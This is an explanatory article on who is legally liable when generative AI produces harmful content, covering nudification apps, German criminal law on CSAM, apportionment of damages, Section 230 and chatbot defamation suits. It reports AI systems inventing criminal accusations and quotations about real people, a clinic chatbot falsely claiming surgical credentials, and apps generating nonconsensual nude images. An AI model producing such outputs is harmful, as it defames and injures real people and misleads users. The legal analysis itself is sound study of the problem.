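# Who is liable when AI generates harmful content on request

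## How on-request generation differs from distribution

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, sound and video in response to typed requests. Some of that output is unlawful, such as a faked nude of a real person or a false accusation of a crime. Courts and prosecutors then have to decide who is liable. The candidates include the person who typed the request, the company behind the app, the company that runs the model and the organisation that built it.

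Internet law mostly developed around distribution, in which someone makes a file, someone uploads it, a service stores it and other people view it. In on-request generation, a system produces new content in answer to one user's request. The content did not exist before the request, and it may never be uploaded, stored as a shared copy or seen by anyone but that user.

Five roles recur in the disputes. A releaser publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run or alter without involving its maker. An API provider keeps a model on its own computers and sells other software access to it. A wrapper app is an app or website whose outputs come from a model someone else built. A host stores or serves models, apps or outputs that others supply. The end user makes the request. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

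Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide the chain differently, into developers, deployers and users, and add the recipient, who is affected by an AI system without taking any part in its use. They also warn that the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for what they call the user, so the same word can refer to different companies in different documents.

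### One image, uploaded

Suppose a man wants a fake nude of a former colleague, and the law where they both live forbids making or showing one. In the older pattern, he pays a skilled photo editor to paste her face onto another body, then posts the result on a forum. The editor knows what the picture is and can refuse the job. The forum's host never sees the request, and probably notices the picture only if someone complains. The host earns a little advertising money from visitors, most of whom it can't identify. The editor and the uploader may use pseudonyms, but the host is easier to trace because it has servers, a bank account and perhaps a registered address.

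The host is easy to regulate even though it did the least. The file sits in one place, the woman or a friend can find and report it, and deleting it once stops many people from seeing it.

### The same image, made on request

Now the man uploads a photograph from her public profile to a "nudification" app, pays for a few credits and asks for the same picture. The app passes the job to a model, and the image comes back within seconds without his having to persuade an editor. He saves it to his phone, so there is no page for her to find.

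| Role | Sees the request | Can refuse it | Profits from it | Can the victim find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser | No, once someone has downloaded the model | Only in advance, through training and built-in safeguards | Indirectly, if at all | Usually |
| API provider | Yes, if it looks | Yes, each time, or by cutting off the app | Fees for use | Usually |
| Wrapper app | Yes, with the photograph | Yes | Credits, subscriptions or advertising | Often not |
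| Host | Rarely | Not a single request; it can drop the app or the model | Hosting fees | Usually |
| End user | Writes it | Can decide not to ask | Rarely | Only if logs or a shared copy lead to him |

Liability depends a lot on how the model reached the public. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest legal analysis, which covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) under German criminal law. Two computer scientists wrote a template scenario that runs from a model's development to the sharing of its output. Public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and legal scholars then separately assessed who would be liable as the details changed, and resolved their disagreements in joint sessions. Their analysis is an expert reading of statutes that is not yet backed by court rulings.

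The starting case is a general-purpose model that anyone can download. A user who asks it for an illegal image is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted with intent, which includes knowingly accepting the risk. German criminal law punishes individuals, so at a company the person responsible is its legal representative. State-of-the-art safeguards make that charge unlikely, while missing or outdated ones can count as evidence that the person accepted the risk.

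Safeguards for a downloadable model must be in place when it is downloaded, because the releaser has no control afterwards, whereas a hosted service's safeguards are assessed again with every request. If a third party has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is less directly connected to the crime.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to host a model rather than release it, because a host can update its filters and cut people off. They partly acknowledge a drawback for the developer, which is that a host able to watch its users may also learn what they are doing, and that knowledge brings duties to act. A developer that releases a model can't see how people use it or fix problems afterward.

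### What happens to the tools built for files

Notice and takedown is the best known of these tools. It usually works through a safe harbour, a rule that frees an intermediary from liability for other people's content if it meets set conditions. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues apply it, a service that stores illegal images escapes criminal liability as long as it has no actual knowledge of them and blocks or removes them without delay once it does. (In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields services from much liability for what others provide.)

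When only the man has seen the image, nobody is in a position to send the notice. If the app keeps a history of its users' pictures, the storage rule still covers those copies, and a complaint could in principle get them deleted. But the app could still make the picture again a minute later, and a rule about storing content does not settle who is liable for generating it.

Matching against lists of known files cannot detect a newly generated image. A service computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded picture and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already identified. A new picture is not yet on any list. Matching can still catch a known abuse image that a user uploads for alteration, and it can catch later copies of a generated picture once someone has found and listed it. To catch a new picture when it first appears, the service needs another tool,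 such as a filter that screens requests or a classifier that checks outputs. Both tools miss some harmful material and flag some harmless material.

Offences of publishing or distributing require someone else to receive the material. If the user generates an image and keeps it, prosecutors must rely on offences of making or possessing such material, where those exist. German law punishes generating realistic CSAM even when nobody else sees it, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues find that generating drawings or cartoons can be an offence only if the user intends to disseminate them.

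In practice the two patterns mix. If the man sends the picture to a group chat or posts it on a forum, that copy has an uploader, a host and viewers, so the older tools work for it, but not against the app that made it. Sharing can still increase the provider's liability. Under German law, a provider who knows that CSAM is circulating through the service's own sharing feature and lets it continue may be aiding its distribution as well as its creation. A provider who knowingly sells user histories containing such images could be charged as a main offender.

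Defamation law has a similar threshold. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements on English law do not bind courts, published its view of AI harms in July 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce would treat someone as a publisher of AI output if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A business is more likely to meet this test if it first reviews the output by hand, or if it sets up an AI system to publish statements to the public.

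### The kinds of liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrongful act, and secondary liability is liability for helping or causing someone else's. The two are fairly easy to separate when a person edits a picture and uploads it to a forum, because that person made the picture and the forum only stored it. On-request generation blurs the distinction because the user only describes the picture and the company's software makes it. The company can be described as the picture's maker or as the seller of a tool, and a good deal of litigation depends on which description applies.

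Claims also differ in whether they require fault. Negligence, the most common fault-based claim, requires a failure to take reasonable care that leads to foreseeable harm. Strict liability requires no carelessness. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer could be liable even after taking all reasonable precautions, according to Lawfare's account of the rule's origins. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EU law applies strict product liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026 and that no US jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI. In England, strict liability probably covers little beyond AI inside physical products, according to *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a summary of the taskforce's statement by the law firm Freshfields.

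The user's own decision is an obstacle to negligence claims against a model maker. The taskforce compares the maker to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers stab people but is not normally liable, because the attacker's free choice breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields lists exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or where the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts must be for its maker to be liable. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about US law with the example of telephone makers, who are not liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. On this reasoning, the maker of the nudification app in the example is much more likely to be liable than the maker of a general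 image model underneath it.

The knife comparison fits an API provider less well than it fits a developer that releases a model for others to run. A knife maker is absent when the buyer uses the knife, but an API provider's computers carry out each request, and the provider could refuse it.

A victim can also sue under product liability law, where everyone in the chain of commerce can be liable and can sort out afterwards who ultimately pays. But US courts make an exception for component suppliers, who are liable only if the component itself was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if they were substantially involved in fitting it. Wang and colleagues doubt that courts can apply this exception neatly to AI, because once someone has retrained a model and built it into an app, the original component can no longer be separated from what was added.

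### Who pays when the others cannot

Suppose the woman sues, and the court sets her damages at $100,000. It puts 60% of the fault on the user, who has no money, 30% on the app, which nobody can trace, and 10% on the model maker, which is solvent.

Under several liability each defendant owes only its own share. She collects $10,000 from the model maker and nothing from the others. Under joint and several liability she may collect the whole sum from any defendant who bears part of the fault, so the model maker owes her $100,000. It can then sue the other two for contribution, meaning repayment of their shares. Against a penniless man and an untraceable app that right is worth nothing. (The vocabulary is treacherous. H2O's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, a page in an open legal casebook, notes that some jurisdictions use "several liability" in nearly the opposite of its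 older sense.)

The argument for the harsher rule, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, is that leaving an innocent person uncompensated is worse than overcharging a defendant who did a little wrong and can pay. Every US state once had that rule, and most have since modified it. Some apply it only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. That would not help her, because the man is above that threshold but has no money, and the model maker is far below it. Other states divide any uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The model maker is the only one left, so it would again owe $100,000.

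Her own fault could reduce what she collects. Suppose the jury shifts 10 percentage points of fault from the man to her, perhaps because she kept the photograph public. She would then collect $90,000 under joint and several liability and still $10,000 under several liability. Under proportional reassignment, she and the model maker, each 10% at fault, would split the uncollectible part equally, so she would collect $50,000. In the few places that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, any fault of her own bars the claim.

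That is a real risk. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in scenarios where generative AI had contributed to accidental harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. About 36% put some fault on the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that a system cannot bear fault because it is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the cases where the AI had received blame, some of it moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company that deployed the system. The figure was 27% on a stricter count, which allows for everyone's share growing in proportion. None of the scenarios involved intent, so it is uncertain whether this would happen to a woman whose former colleague had acted deliberately.

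His intent also complicates how liability is divided, because US states disagree on how to weigh a deliberate wrongdoer against a careless company that failed to stop him. Indiana's Supreme Court considered this in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), excerpted by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a case about a motel owner's duty to protect a guest from a foreseeable crime. The guest's estate asked the court to apply a rule from the Restatement, an influential summary of US law, that whoever fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong also owes the wrongdoer's share. The court refused, citing Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota in support, and the owner paid only for his own percentage. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have reasoned instead that a careless party should not pay less by pointing to the crime it had a duty to prevent. For an AI company that skipped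 its safeguards, which state's law applies could matter more than the finding of 10%.

### Putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists ask which rule would have prevented the picture at the lowest cost, rather than who deserves blame for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". If a filter costs the app's operator $5,000 a year and prevents $60,000 of harm, making the operator pay for the harm gives it a reason to buy the filter. This reasoning is weaker when several parties could each prevent part of the harm.

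The following figures are invented, and no real court has figures like them, but they show the problem. Suppose the images do $100,000 of harm a year and the app company's filter prevents $60,000 of it. The API provider could halve the remaining $40,000 with a check that costs $8,000. If only the app company is liable, it buys its filter, but the provider has no reason of its own to spend $8,000 to save other people $20,000. The app company could pay the provider to run the check if it has the money and intends to stay in business. Several liability with a 10% share for the provider does not solve this, because the check would reduce the provider's bill only from $4,000 to $2,000. If the app company has no money, joint and several liability does give the provider enough reason to run the check. But the provider still pays for $20,000 of harm that it could not cheaply prevent, which may lead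 it to raise prices or turn away lawful customers.

Knowledge is also split between developers and users. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not what people will do with the models, while users know their own purposes but little about the weaknesses. They conclude that placing the whole burden on one party makes it responsible for things outside its knowledge and control.

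The threat of damages does not deter users who cannot pay them, which strengthens the case for also holding the model's supplier liable. The LessWrong essay *Principles for product liability with application to AI* uses the example of guns to argue that sellers should be liable for damage far beyond what the buyer could pay, which would push them to know their customers and insure the public against the harm those customers cause. An API provider could perhaps do that, but someone who releases an open-weight model has no customer list, so the proposal would be close to a tax on publishing such models. Whether that is a flaw or the intended effect depends on how much harm one expects from them.

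### What the services' own terms do

Companies also divide the risk by contract, including through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a paper on copyright and generative models, notes that many AI services already indemnify their users against copyright claims, with conditions on how the user behaves. For harmful content in general, consumer terms instead have the user indemnify the company.

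Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from the position of an EU customer. They drew up 59 questions and archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025. Four annotators worked in pairs, two to each service. In 57 instances only one of a pair had recorded an answer, and in 29 the two answers conflicted. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms reread the text with each pair until they agreed.

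All six services make users solely responsible and liable for their inputs and outputs, including when third parties complain. None accepts liability for outputs or offers guidance on how users could control what the model produces. All six reserve the right to suspend or terminate accounts for violations. Pandit and colleagues object that an output depends as much on the company's model and hidden instructions as on the user's request. They think such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, though a court would have to decide that. The sample is small and leaves out xAI, whose Grok chatbot has drawn much of the litigation over images. Three services changed their terms or policies soon after the analysis, but a preliminary look suggested that the main problems remained.

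Lilian Edwards and colleagues found similar clauses in an earlier analysis of 13 providers, which Pandit and colleagues cite. Edwards's group read the clauses as an attempt by AI companies to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like the forum host in the older pattern.

The terms don't bind the woman in the picture, because a contract creates duties between the people who agreed to it and she never opened an account. She can sue the app, the API provider or the releaser under whatever law makes them liable to her, and the terms are no defence to her claim. At most, they let a company that has paid her try to recover the money from the user, who in the example has none. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that under German criminal law, a clause forbidding CSAM does not shield the person responsible for a model, and that a prosecutor could use it as evidence that this person had foreseen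 the risk and accepted it.

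## False statements by chatbots and Section 230

A company's terms of service don't stop outsiders from suing it, but a US statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, might. It blocks most civil claims that would hold an online service responsible for what someone else wrote. If it covers chatbots, a person usually can't recover anything from the company for a chatbot's false statement that they committed a crime, however careless the company was. If it doesn't, the person still has to win an ordinary defamation case. OpenAI won the best-known American case to reach the defamation question.

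### The text and the Roommates.com test

Under Section 230(c)(1), "no provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is roughly anything that lets many users access a server, including websites, search engines and online chatbots.

A service is immune only for information provided by "another" provider. A newspaper's website is immune for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. One piece of information can have several providers, because the statutory definition covers any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so a federal prosecutor could charge a company over CSAM regardless of what the courts decide about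 chatbots and defamation.

Almost every service helps its users create content in some way, even if it only gives them a text box, so courts needed a test for how much help makes a service lose Section 230 protection. They usually use the one from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people who had a room with people who wanted one. Users had to choose answers from menus about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and about what they would accept in a roommate, before they could use the site. The site used the answers to filter search results and emails. Users could also write anything under "Additional Comments", and some wrote that they wanted no one of a particular race. Two fair-housing groups sued over the menu questions, the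 filtering and the comments.

The court held that a service is a co-developer of unlawful content when it "contributes materially" to what allegedly makes that content illegal. Roommates.com had written the questions, required answers and sorted people by their answers. It had no immunity for these acts because they were what the groups called discrimination. It was immune for the comments because it had supplied only a blank space. The judges contrasted the menus with "neutral tools", such as an ordinary search engine, which someone can use to look for a white roommate but which adds nothing to the discrimination. They also said that a website stays immune if it corrects the spelling in a user's message. It loses immunity if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork, because that edit makes the message defamatory.

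In 2012 the same court decided that the housing statute did not apply to people choosing whom to live with, so Roommates.com was not liable even though it had lost its immunity.

### Applying the test to four outputs

Suppose a local newspaper reports that police questioned a shop manager, Dana Reyes, about a theft and then cleared her.

A search engine that quotes the newspaper's sentence about the questioning is almost certainly immune, because the newspaper provided the words. Courts have applied this protection broadly. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search result seemed to connect him to a case of indecency with a child. The web page listed his own, unrelated lawsuit directly after that case, and Google's automatic extract joined the two with only an ellipsis. A federal appeals court found Google immune because all the text came from the page.

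Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, are less sure that quoting is always protected. They describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the system's selection made the answer dangerous, and they think a court might refuse immunity for that. *O'Kroley* is some evidence that courts will be more forgiving, although a reader in that case could have clicked the link and seen the mistake.

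A chatbot's summary of the article is harder to classify. If it reads "Police questioned Reyes about a theft", it omits that they cleared her, and a court could treat the omission as trimming for length or as a change of meaning, like deleting the word "not". If it reads "Police arrested Reyes for theft", it makes an accusation that the newspaper never made, and the chatbot's operator seems to be at least partly its author. The operator might be immune for only one of these sentences, even if both appeared in the same paragraph.

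Suppose a user asks who Dana Reyes is, and the chatbot falsely says she spent two years in prison for embezzlement and quotes an invented prosecutor. No newspaper wrote that, and the user did not suggest it. The search engine in the court's example only looked for what the user typed, whereas the chatbot's output is itself the defamatory statement. This difference weakens the argument the company could make that the chatbot is a neutral tool because it handles every question in the same way. The company has a better argument if the user asked for a news story about Reyes embezzling money, because the user then supplied the accusation, though the chatbot still invented the prosecutor.

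The man from the earlier example, who uploads a photograph of his former colleague and asks for a nude, supplies both the picture and the unlawful purpose. His case is about as close as on-request generation comes to the neutral-tools defence. A company that sells photo-editing software is not responsible for what someone paints with it, but here the software itself made the naked body, which is the part the law forbids, from an instruction of perhaps five words. The maker of an app built only for such pictures would struggle to call it neutral, while the maker of a general image editor could at least argue the point, as may happen in the suits over Grok's images.

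### The arguments over chatbots

The internet-law specialist Jess Miers argued for immunity in 2023 on the ground that other people supply everything essential to a chatbot's output. A chatbot generates nothing until a user writes a prompt, and its model learned its words and associations from text that third parties wrote. Its operator doesn't choose the subject or know what the answer will be. The statute's definitions extend to providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is arguably a digest. Courts have already protected search extracts that no human at the search company reviewed. The privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to keep extending the protection as far as possible, and pointed to decisions that excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral".

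Section 230 is valuable to companies largely because it ends lawsuits before the expense of gathering evidence. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about millions of people, and some answers will be wrong. If each mistake could lead to years of litigation, a small company might stop its chatbot from answering questions about people.

The counterargument is that training data supplies vocabulary and patterns but not the accusation. An article in the Daily Journal by a lawyer for Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google, cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's reply that people also build their sentences from words they have met before, and that this has never excused them from defamation. The lawyer has an obvious interest, but the reply seems right. Justice Neil Gorsuch said at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that artificial intelligence "generates poetry", and that such content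 goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting. The two legislators who drafted Section 230 have also said that it doesn't cover chatbots. None of these opinions binds a court, and Reason magazine notes that the subject remains hotly debated.

The words "in whole or in part" are the biggest problem for the companies. Even if the user who wrote the prompt and the millions of people whose writing went into the training data are information content providers, the company can be one too. To be immune for an invented accusation, it has to show that it was not even partly responsible for creating the accusation, which is difficult when its own software generated each word.

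### Why a system's design matters

Henderson and colleagues, who work in computer science and law, conclude that a chatbot's immunity under Section 230 depends on how it produces its text. They place systems on a rough scale. A basic language model, which imitates patterns in its training data, is unlikely to be immune for new content. A system that can only quote existing pages resembles a search engine and is probably immune.

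Many current products fall between the two because they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and then writes an answer based on them. This makes the answer more like a search extract, but the system can still add a claim that appears in none of the documents. Links to sources may then make the company's position worse, because they make the unsupported claim look sourced.

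Companies often train chatbots on human feedback, paying contractors to write example answers and rate the model's output. This can make a chatbot safer, but a company that writes its own examples looks more like an author. If it relied on ratings from ordinary users, it would have a better claim that the content came from others, but those users could push the model towards abusive output. The safer training method could therefore weaken a company's legal position. The researchers oppose both blanket immunity and blanket liability, and urge courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

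Henderson and colleagues also conclude that a host offering a chatbot that runs on somebody else's model is probably immune, even if the model's creator is not. This fits the statute's wording, because the model's creator is "another" provider in relation to the host. Wrapper apps would benefit greatly if courts treated them as hosts, though an app that adds its own instructions to each prompt would find it harder to claim that status. A model that runs entirely on a user's own device may not involve an interactive computer service at all, because there is no server. The researchers add that a trivial design change, such as having the program check the time online, might bring it back within the definition.

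### What courts and Congress have done

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a false statement that a chatbot composed on its own. The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), concerned advertisements. Investors lost money after swindlers advertised a Chinese penny stock on Facebook and Instagram to inflate its price. The investors alleged that the swindlers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates additional text and images around an advertiser's message.

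Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating the advertisements, both Meta and the swindlers had provided them (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). He accepted that the tool would not have produced the text without the swindlers' prompting, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". If other courts agree, the argument that the user's prompt supplies the content will be harder to defend.

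On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its software had helped write them, and he considered the algorithms neutral tools. Together, the two rulings draw a line between generating content and distributing it. The same court's ruling in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) is consistent with that line. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court held that a platform does not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate other people's posts.

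*Bouck* is weak authority, however. The judge decided only that the investors' allegations, if true, would defeat the immunity, and the tool had embellished a fraud its users had started. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the case anyway, because a federal statute bars many state-law suits over false statements in securities sales. Meta had argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, as the investors said, the suit was about Meta's own false statements and fell under that statute. The legal scholar Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a familiar trap in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 defeats the rest of the claim. A colleague of Seeborg's dismissed two similar cases in July on the same ground.

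The leading defamation cases have not settled whether Section 230 protects chatbot output, because the companies have not pressed the point. Google made three arguments in its motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Judge Adams, 2026), a Delaware suit, and none relied on Section 230. It even assumed, for that motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The judgment for OpenAI in *Walters* did not rest on Section 230 either. Perhaps the companies would rather win on other grounds than risk a precedent against all of them.

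An appeal court's answer may now take longer. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that in August the Ninth Circuit refused to let Meta immediately appeal a trial judge's decision to deny it immunity. In courts that follow this ruling, a company that loses on Section 230 will usually have to fight the rest of the case before it can appeal, and many defendants settle first. Cope works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and objects to the ruling because the cost falls on small services as well as on Meta.

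Congress could settle the matter by amending Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried in June 2023 with S.1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the immunity for claims and charges involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz objected when Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Fortune reports that Hawley has since argued for repealing Section 230 altogether. The bill may have slightly helped AI companies because, as Henderson and colleagues note, a proposal to exclude chatbots from the immunity implies that they might already be covered.

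### How OpenAI won without immunity

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a news site on the same subject, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint and got accurate summaries. When he supplied a link instead, ChatGPT first returned a message that it could not open links, then generated a summary in which the foundation was suing Walters for embezzling its money while he was its treasurer. Walters had no part in the lawsuit and had never been the treasurer. Riehl realized within a couple of hours that the summary was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court.

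In defamation law, "publication" means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. A chatbot's statement to one user in a private chat can therefore meet this requirement, whereas an offence of distributing images may not cover images generated in a private chat. But the other parts of a defamation claim are harder to prove when only one person has read the statement, because the court can examine what that person knew and believed.

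OpenAI argued from the start that Riehl knew the output was false and that its terms of use warned of errors. In January 2024 the judge declined to dismiss the case on those grounds, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). After both sides had gathered their evidence, she ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

She found that the output was not defamatory in context. Riehl did not believe it, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, had just received the message about links, and could compare the output with material he had about the real lawsuit.

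The judge also found no fault on OpenAI's part. An American defamation claimant must normally prove at least negligence, and a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it invented things. The judge required evidence about the specific output, and she saw none that anyone at OpenAI could have known it would probably be false. Walters also offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert.

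Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm. He also had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, which Georgia law requires of anyone seeking punitive damages.

The reasoning about disclaimers could protect AI companies widely, but the case is a weak basis for such broad protection. Riehl was unusually well equipped to check the answer and did so at once. A customer choosing between two local builders is less likely to investigate. A warning that some answers are wrong doesn't identify which ones, and Henderson and colleagues observe that a model's false statements read just like its true ones, complete with invented quotations.

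### Wolf River Electric and the suits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer in Minnesota, has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. PPC Land reports that in late 2024 the company's sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers told them they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results, and alleges that none of the linked sources contained the claim. It sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

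Wolf River's complaint describes specific losses. For example, one customer brought up the supposed lawsuit in March 2025 and gave up a $150,000 contract, although the chief executive had explained that the story was false. The customer evidently believed the output despite any warnings that came with it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because of the financial losses and because the company does not seem to be a public figure. If Wolf River is not a public figure, it will not need to prove actual malice to recover its losses.

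In a letter sent with the complaint, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. No court has tested these figures. The only substantial ruling so far is about which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court on 9 June 2025, but that was too late. It had 30 days from when it could tell that enough money was at stake, and it could tell that from Wolf River's letter in March. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, which is the latest step on record. No judge has yet decided whether the statements were defamatory, whether Google was at fault or whether it is immune.

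Another way for a plaintiff to avoid the outcome in *Walters* is to warn the company first. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025 about false statements by its AI products. His suit concerns 22 outputs that he dates between 14 August and 17 October, after both letters. According to these outputs, multiple women had accused him of sexual assault, he had shot a man in the leg, and he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true.

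Adams refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. She thought it possible that the letters had listed the same accusations, and that people at Google who could have stopped the accusations did nothing. That would be some evidence of actual malice, although Starbuck must eventually show that the individuals responsible, and not just the company, had the knowledge. Google objected that he had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no rule that required him to at this stage. How Google could have fixed it will matter later, because a model, like the nudification app, can generate the same thing again.

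She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence, including what warnings Riehl had received. Also, a claimant in Delaware need not show that the reader believed the statement. But the ruling depends heavily on Delaware's low threshold for starting a lawsuit, which requires only that success be possible. Starbuck bases his claim of a mass audience on Google's own AI, which generated a figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him. It also generated text about a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google pointed out that he can hardly call its AI unreliable and then rely on it. The judge let both allegations stand for now. They look weak, because a language model has no record of what other people have seen unless someone connects it to one, and its account of its own design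 may be invented, like the accusations against him.

A federal judge in Illinois has let part of a similar claim go ahead. James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's legal news report *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says that he complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error", and that false claims about his criminal record kept appearing until late September 2026. Google relied on its disclaimer, but the judge treated whether one had appeared as a disputed fact.

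Courts in these cases will have to decide when a company knows something that only its software has processed. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no human had looked at the advertisements, because it screened them automatically. Judge Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and that this did not excuse it. Goldman finds that answer too quick, because so much screening is now automated and Seeborg did not explain when a machine's processing should count as a company's knowledge. A letter to the legal department avoids this problem because a person presumably reads it.

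Proving fault can be difficult outside defamation too. Henderson and colleagues compare a chatbot that gives a user instructions for a murder to a 1990s case about a published manual for contract killers. The victims' families could sue the publisher, but only because it had, unusually, conceded that it intended to assist criminals. General knowledge that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice would probably not be enough. Carelessness may not be enough either. In another case, a court refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide that described a deadly species as edible. Some plaintiffs therefore challenge the product's design instead of its words, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that such claims have sometimes avoided Section 230 as well.

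### Two German rulings

German courts reached the question of responsibility faster, partly because Germany has no equivalent of Section 230's broad immunity and partly because the claimants sought orders to stop the false statements rather than compensation. German courts can grant such orders without proof that the defendant was careless.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify, a company that runs a website for a cosmetic medicine practice. The site's chatbot booked appointments and answered questions. According to Eckert's *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable* (2026), it described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer association sued. The court rejected the company's argument that the chatbot was a third party and ordered the company to stop making the false claim. DLA Piper's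 *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision with a Canadian one from 2024, in which an airline had to honour what its website's chatbot had told a passenger. On this view, a business is responsible for its chatbot's statements as it is for the rest of its website.

That conclusion is easier to reach when a business uses a chatbot to tell customers about itself. The clinic knew its directors' qualifications and stood to gain from the mistake. Google knows much less about the millions of people and companies its summaries describe.

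The Regional Court of Munich held Google responsible on 28 May 2026 after AI Overviews wrongly linked two publishers to scams and dubious business practices, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. Google has said that the summaries are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, which is close to the American argument that third parties supply the content. It also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reports that the judges disagreed, because an overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. In *Walters*, by contrast, warnings and the chance to check the chatbot's answer helped OpenAI win.

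The order, which PPC Land describes as a preliminary injunction, forbids Google to repeat specific false claims about the publishers. Google must also pay 80% of the legal costs and has said it will appeal. The Hamm ruling is not final either. The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

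### The Hangzhou ruling

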